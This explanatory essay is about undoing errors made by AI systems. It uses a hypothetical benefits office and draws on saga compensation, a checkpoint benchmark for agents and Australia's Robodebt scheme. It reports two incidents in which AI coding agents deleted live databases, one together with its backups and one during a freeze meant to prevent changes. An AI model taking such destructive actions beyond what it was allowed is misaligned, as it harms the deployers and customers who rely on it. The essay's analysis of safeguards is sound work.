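A staged release limits the number of errors to repair. Suppose a new version of the AI raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, and the office needs three days to notice. If the new version drafts all 1,000 decisions a day, it will produce 300 wrong drafts in that time. If it drafts only 50 a day, it will produce 15, and reviewers can read each day's 50 in ten hours. Small stages are less useful against rare faults. The payslip layout that the AI misread appeared in 95 of 12,000 drafts, so a stage of 50 a day would have included one about every two and a half days.

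The office could also hold its refusal letters for two days before posting them. If staff found an error in that time, they could correct the letter before the claimant or housing support acted on it. The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to look for errors, for example by comparing incomes with new payroll data. Otherwise the office would send the same mistakes two days later, and people with good grounds for appeal would have to wait longer to start.

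### Compensating for what cannot be erased

The idea of compensating actions has a long history in databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with database jobs that take hours or days. A database normally completes a job entirely or not at all, and it often locks the records involved until the end, which holds up everyone else. They proposed dividing such a job, which they called a saga, into steps T1, T2, …, Tn that each finish separately. Each step that might need undoing has a compensating step, C1 for T1, C2 for T2 and so on. If the job has to stop after step j, the system works backwards:

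T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

A program booking three flights might find no seat on the third. It would then cancel the second booking and then the first. For each cancellation, it would subtract one from the flight's current number of reservations, because restoring the old number would leave out any bookings other customers had made in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that this method, called compensation, leaves later work intact and produces consistent records, but these may differ from the records that would have existed without the error.

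Garcia-Molina and Salem recognise that compensation has limits. An organisation can follow a mistaken letter with a second letter, or ask a bank to stop a cheque, but it may be unable to compensate for firing a missile. If the compensating step itself contains a bug, they suggest running alternative code or having a programmer repair it, which they call inelegant but practical.

Researchers have recently adapted the method for AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Another system, STRATUS, has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out the details of each compensating action, because the model may invent those details. If the office used such a system to pay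 arrears, a wrong amount would add a second error to the first. Ordinary software could take the amount from the corrected record instead.

Staff also need to know which effects of a decision an undo button will not reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that shows in advance which steps the software will restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. When an official withdraws a refusal, the screen could warn them that the refusal letter has already arrived and that housing support still has the wrong income on record.

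### A test of returning to a checkpoint

Checkpoints are most useful for work that has not yet left the organisation. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on AI agents doing long engineering tasks. The software saves the agent's context and its working files together each time the agent calls its language model. If the agent stops making progress, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and return to it with a note about the failed attempt.

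The researchers built a benchmark of 82 tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. A program checked the requirements in order and reported the first one the agent had not met. A run failed if the agent missed the same requirement on five attempts in a row. The table shows the share of tasks that two OpenAI models completed, averaged over three runs.

| What happened after a failed attempt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
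|---|---|---|
| The agent continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent started again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent continued, and a second AI vetted every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent could return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantages of checkpoints in this table are too large to put down to chance, except for GPT-5.4 mini's lead over starting again. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and resumed each from the same point with two copies of the agent. The copies that could only continue completed 4 of the tasks, while those that could go back completed 15.

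The poor result for vetting is better evidence that a bad checker obstructs work than that organisations should invest in undoing errors instead of preventing them. The vetting model was small, and the software also blocked an action whenever that model failed to give a usable answer. The benchmark measured completed tasks, so blocking a dangerous action earned no credit unless it helped to finish the work.

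Restoring only part of the earlier state was much less effective. GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of tasks when the researchers restored its files but not its context. When they restored its context but not its files, it completed only 43.9%, fewer than the 62.2% it completed by continuing without any restoration. In that case, the files still contained changes that had disappeared from the agent's context. The office would create a similar mismatch if it reset a claim in its own database while housing support still had the false income figure.

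AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service. It also relied on the benchmark's program to report every failure. The office has no such program and may wait weeks for somebody to notice an error.

### What late discovery costs

Suppose the office relied on reversal alone and sent out all 1,000 drafts unread each day, including the 20 wrong ones. It would have 60 decisions to repair if it discovered the errors after three working days, and 600 if it discovered them after 30.

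Other decisions will also have built on the wrong ones, as when housing support cut payments because of a false income. Suppose each uncorrected error leads to one more wrong decision every ten working days. After 30 days, errors from the first day have been in circulation for 29 days and those from the last day for none. The number of later wrong decisions is therefore

20 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) ÷ 10 = 870.

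After three days, it is only 20 × (0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 10 = 6.

| | Found after 3 days | Found after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 600 |
| Later decisions built on them | 6 | 870 |
| Staff time at two hours per repair | 132 hours | 2,940 hours |
| Time for all ten reviewers | 1.7 days | 37 days |

With a delay ten times as long, the repair takes 22 times as much work. This assumes that the office's records identify the affected cases, so staff don't have to reread all 30,000 decisions to find them.

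Even so, repairing errors seems to take the office less time than preventing them. Careful reviewers spend ten hours reading drafts for every error they find. Repairing an error and its consequences takes an average of 2.2 hours after three days and 4.9 hours after 30 days. A manager who considered only staff time would conclude that nobody should check anything, and errors that nobody discovered would add nothing to her count of hours.

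But the delay harms claimants. If each day with a wrong decision causes a claimant trouble equivalent to one hour of work, the average burden per original error rises to 3.2 hours after three days and 19.4 hours after 30. On these figures, an office that discovers its errors within about 14 working days does better by relying on reversal than by checking. Audits that shorten the delay are therefore especially valuable. The calculation fails for harms that do not build up gradually. For example, a family that loses its home on the second day gains little from a correction on the third.

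### A database deleted in nine seconds

Even an error noticed immediately can be hard to reverse. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

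An AI coding agent sent a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and Railway's system deleted the company's database along with its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS lost months of customer data and had a 30-hour outage.

Railway first indicated that it could not recover the database or the backups, but within days it had restored the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware. It also widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which gives customers time to object. Much of the public account of the cause comes from Crane. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7310* (2026) reproduces the press coverage, so it does not confirm his account independently.

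PocketOS knew what it had lost but depended on another company to recover it, so by Waghmare and Sufi's standard it could not undo the deletion itself. Recovering the data also did not give its customers back the 30 hours they had lost. A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent cannot delete it too, so a deployer should keep at least one copy beyond the agent's reach.

Telling an AI agent not to change anything is a weaker protection than withholding the access it needs to make changes. According to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing an agent from the software company Replit in July 2025, the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

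### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what reversal can involve when the wrong decisions are about people. It used fixed rules and no modern AI. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients reported with annual figures from the tax office. If a recipient did not provide payslips to explain a difference, the scheme could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

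This method went wrong when people's earnings varied. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work, so she would appear to owe money for benefits she was entitled to.

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021. He said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

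The government had several chances to stop earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. In 2018, a law firm's draft advice also found a legal problem, but the department that requested it never had it finalised. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in court.

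Refunds began in July 2020, so someone who had paid in early 2017 waited more than three years. The government also cancelled the unpaid debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 a person. In September 2025, after the royal commission had revealed more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Refunds and compensation can make up for some of the harm, but not all of it. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Others described fear, shame and years of worry about money they did not owe.

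Robodebt met some of the conditions for reversal. People complained about wrong debts from early on, and the government had records of whom it had charged and could afford to repay them. But for years nobody with the power to reverse the decisions did so.

### Who can stop the system

If a reviewer in the invented office notices that the AI is misreading payslips, he can correct his own 100 drafts, but the other 900 will still go out unless somebody can stop them. The office therefore needs a person on duty at all times who can halt the system on reasonable suspicion of a fault. A mistaken halt would delay up to 1,000 decisions a day, but staff could clear the backlog once they confirmed the system was working properly.

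Ordering a reversal is a larger decision than stopping the AI, because it may require money for arrears, staff to reopen cases and letters to other agencies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists pausing an agent and rolling back its actions as separate interventions. An organisation can make different people responsible for each. For example, a duty officer could be allowed to stop the AI, while the head of the office would decide on reversals within a fixed number of days.

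The head may be reluctant to stop using the system if he chose it, because he would have to reveal and explain the money lost on it. That money is gone whether he keeps the system or not, so it is no reason to continue. Waiting also makes the explanation harder. In the office's example, he would have to admit to 66 wrong decisions after three days and 1,470 after 30. Robodebt's supporters were in a similar position. The budget had counted on large savings from the scheme, and reversing it meant giving those up, repaying money and admitting that the debts had no legal basis.

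Someone who did not buy or promote the system should therefore be able to order a reversal if the head doesn't. The office can also agree beforehand which results will automatically stop the system. Suppose it audits 15 random decisions a day and stops the AI if three or more are wrong. At the usual 2% error rate, the rule would cause a false alarm about once in 330 working days. If an update raised the error rate to 20%, the rule would have a 60% chance of stopping the AI each day. It would usually miss a rise to 5%, so the office would also need to review audit results over a longer period.

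On the control account, the head becomes more responsible once he knows about the fault, because every later error is one he could have prevented. The organisational account would add protection for the reviewer who reports the fault. The duty account limits the whole approach, because Clifford would not excuse an office that sent out decisions it had no good reason to believe were right, even if it later corrected every error.

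### Rehearsing a reversal

An organisation cannot tell from a written plan whether a reversal will work. The office could rehearse one by choosing an old version of its payslip reader and pretending to find a fault in it at five o'clock on a Friday. Staff would first have to reach someone with the power to halt the AI. They would then list the affected decisions, correct them in a copy of the database, and prepare the payments and letters without sending them. Afterwards, someone outside the team would compare the result with the correct answers.

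The office should time each step. If stopping the AI takes ten minutes but getting approval to pay arrears takes six weeks, better software will not help much. The office should also count the correct decisions that the reversal disturbed and check whether housing support could act on the corrections. At least one rehearsal should begin with the head away, and another with the loss of both the database and its usual backup, as happened at PocketOS.

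Rehearsals can expose exceptions that nobody had considered. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list classed commits, which save changes in the version-control program Git, as restorable. When they tested a standard command for undoing a commit, it did not restore everything if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions.

A few successful rehearsals are only modest evidence that the next reversal will work. If an office rehearses every three months and succeeds ten times in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same reasoning as for an audit that finds no errors. Those ten rehearsals would also take two and a half years, during which the provider may replace the system several times. The office should therefore rehearse again after any major change, before it relies on its ability to undo the new system's mistakes.
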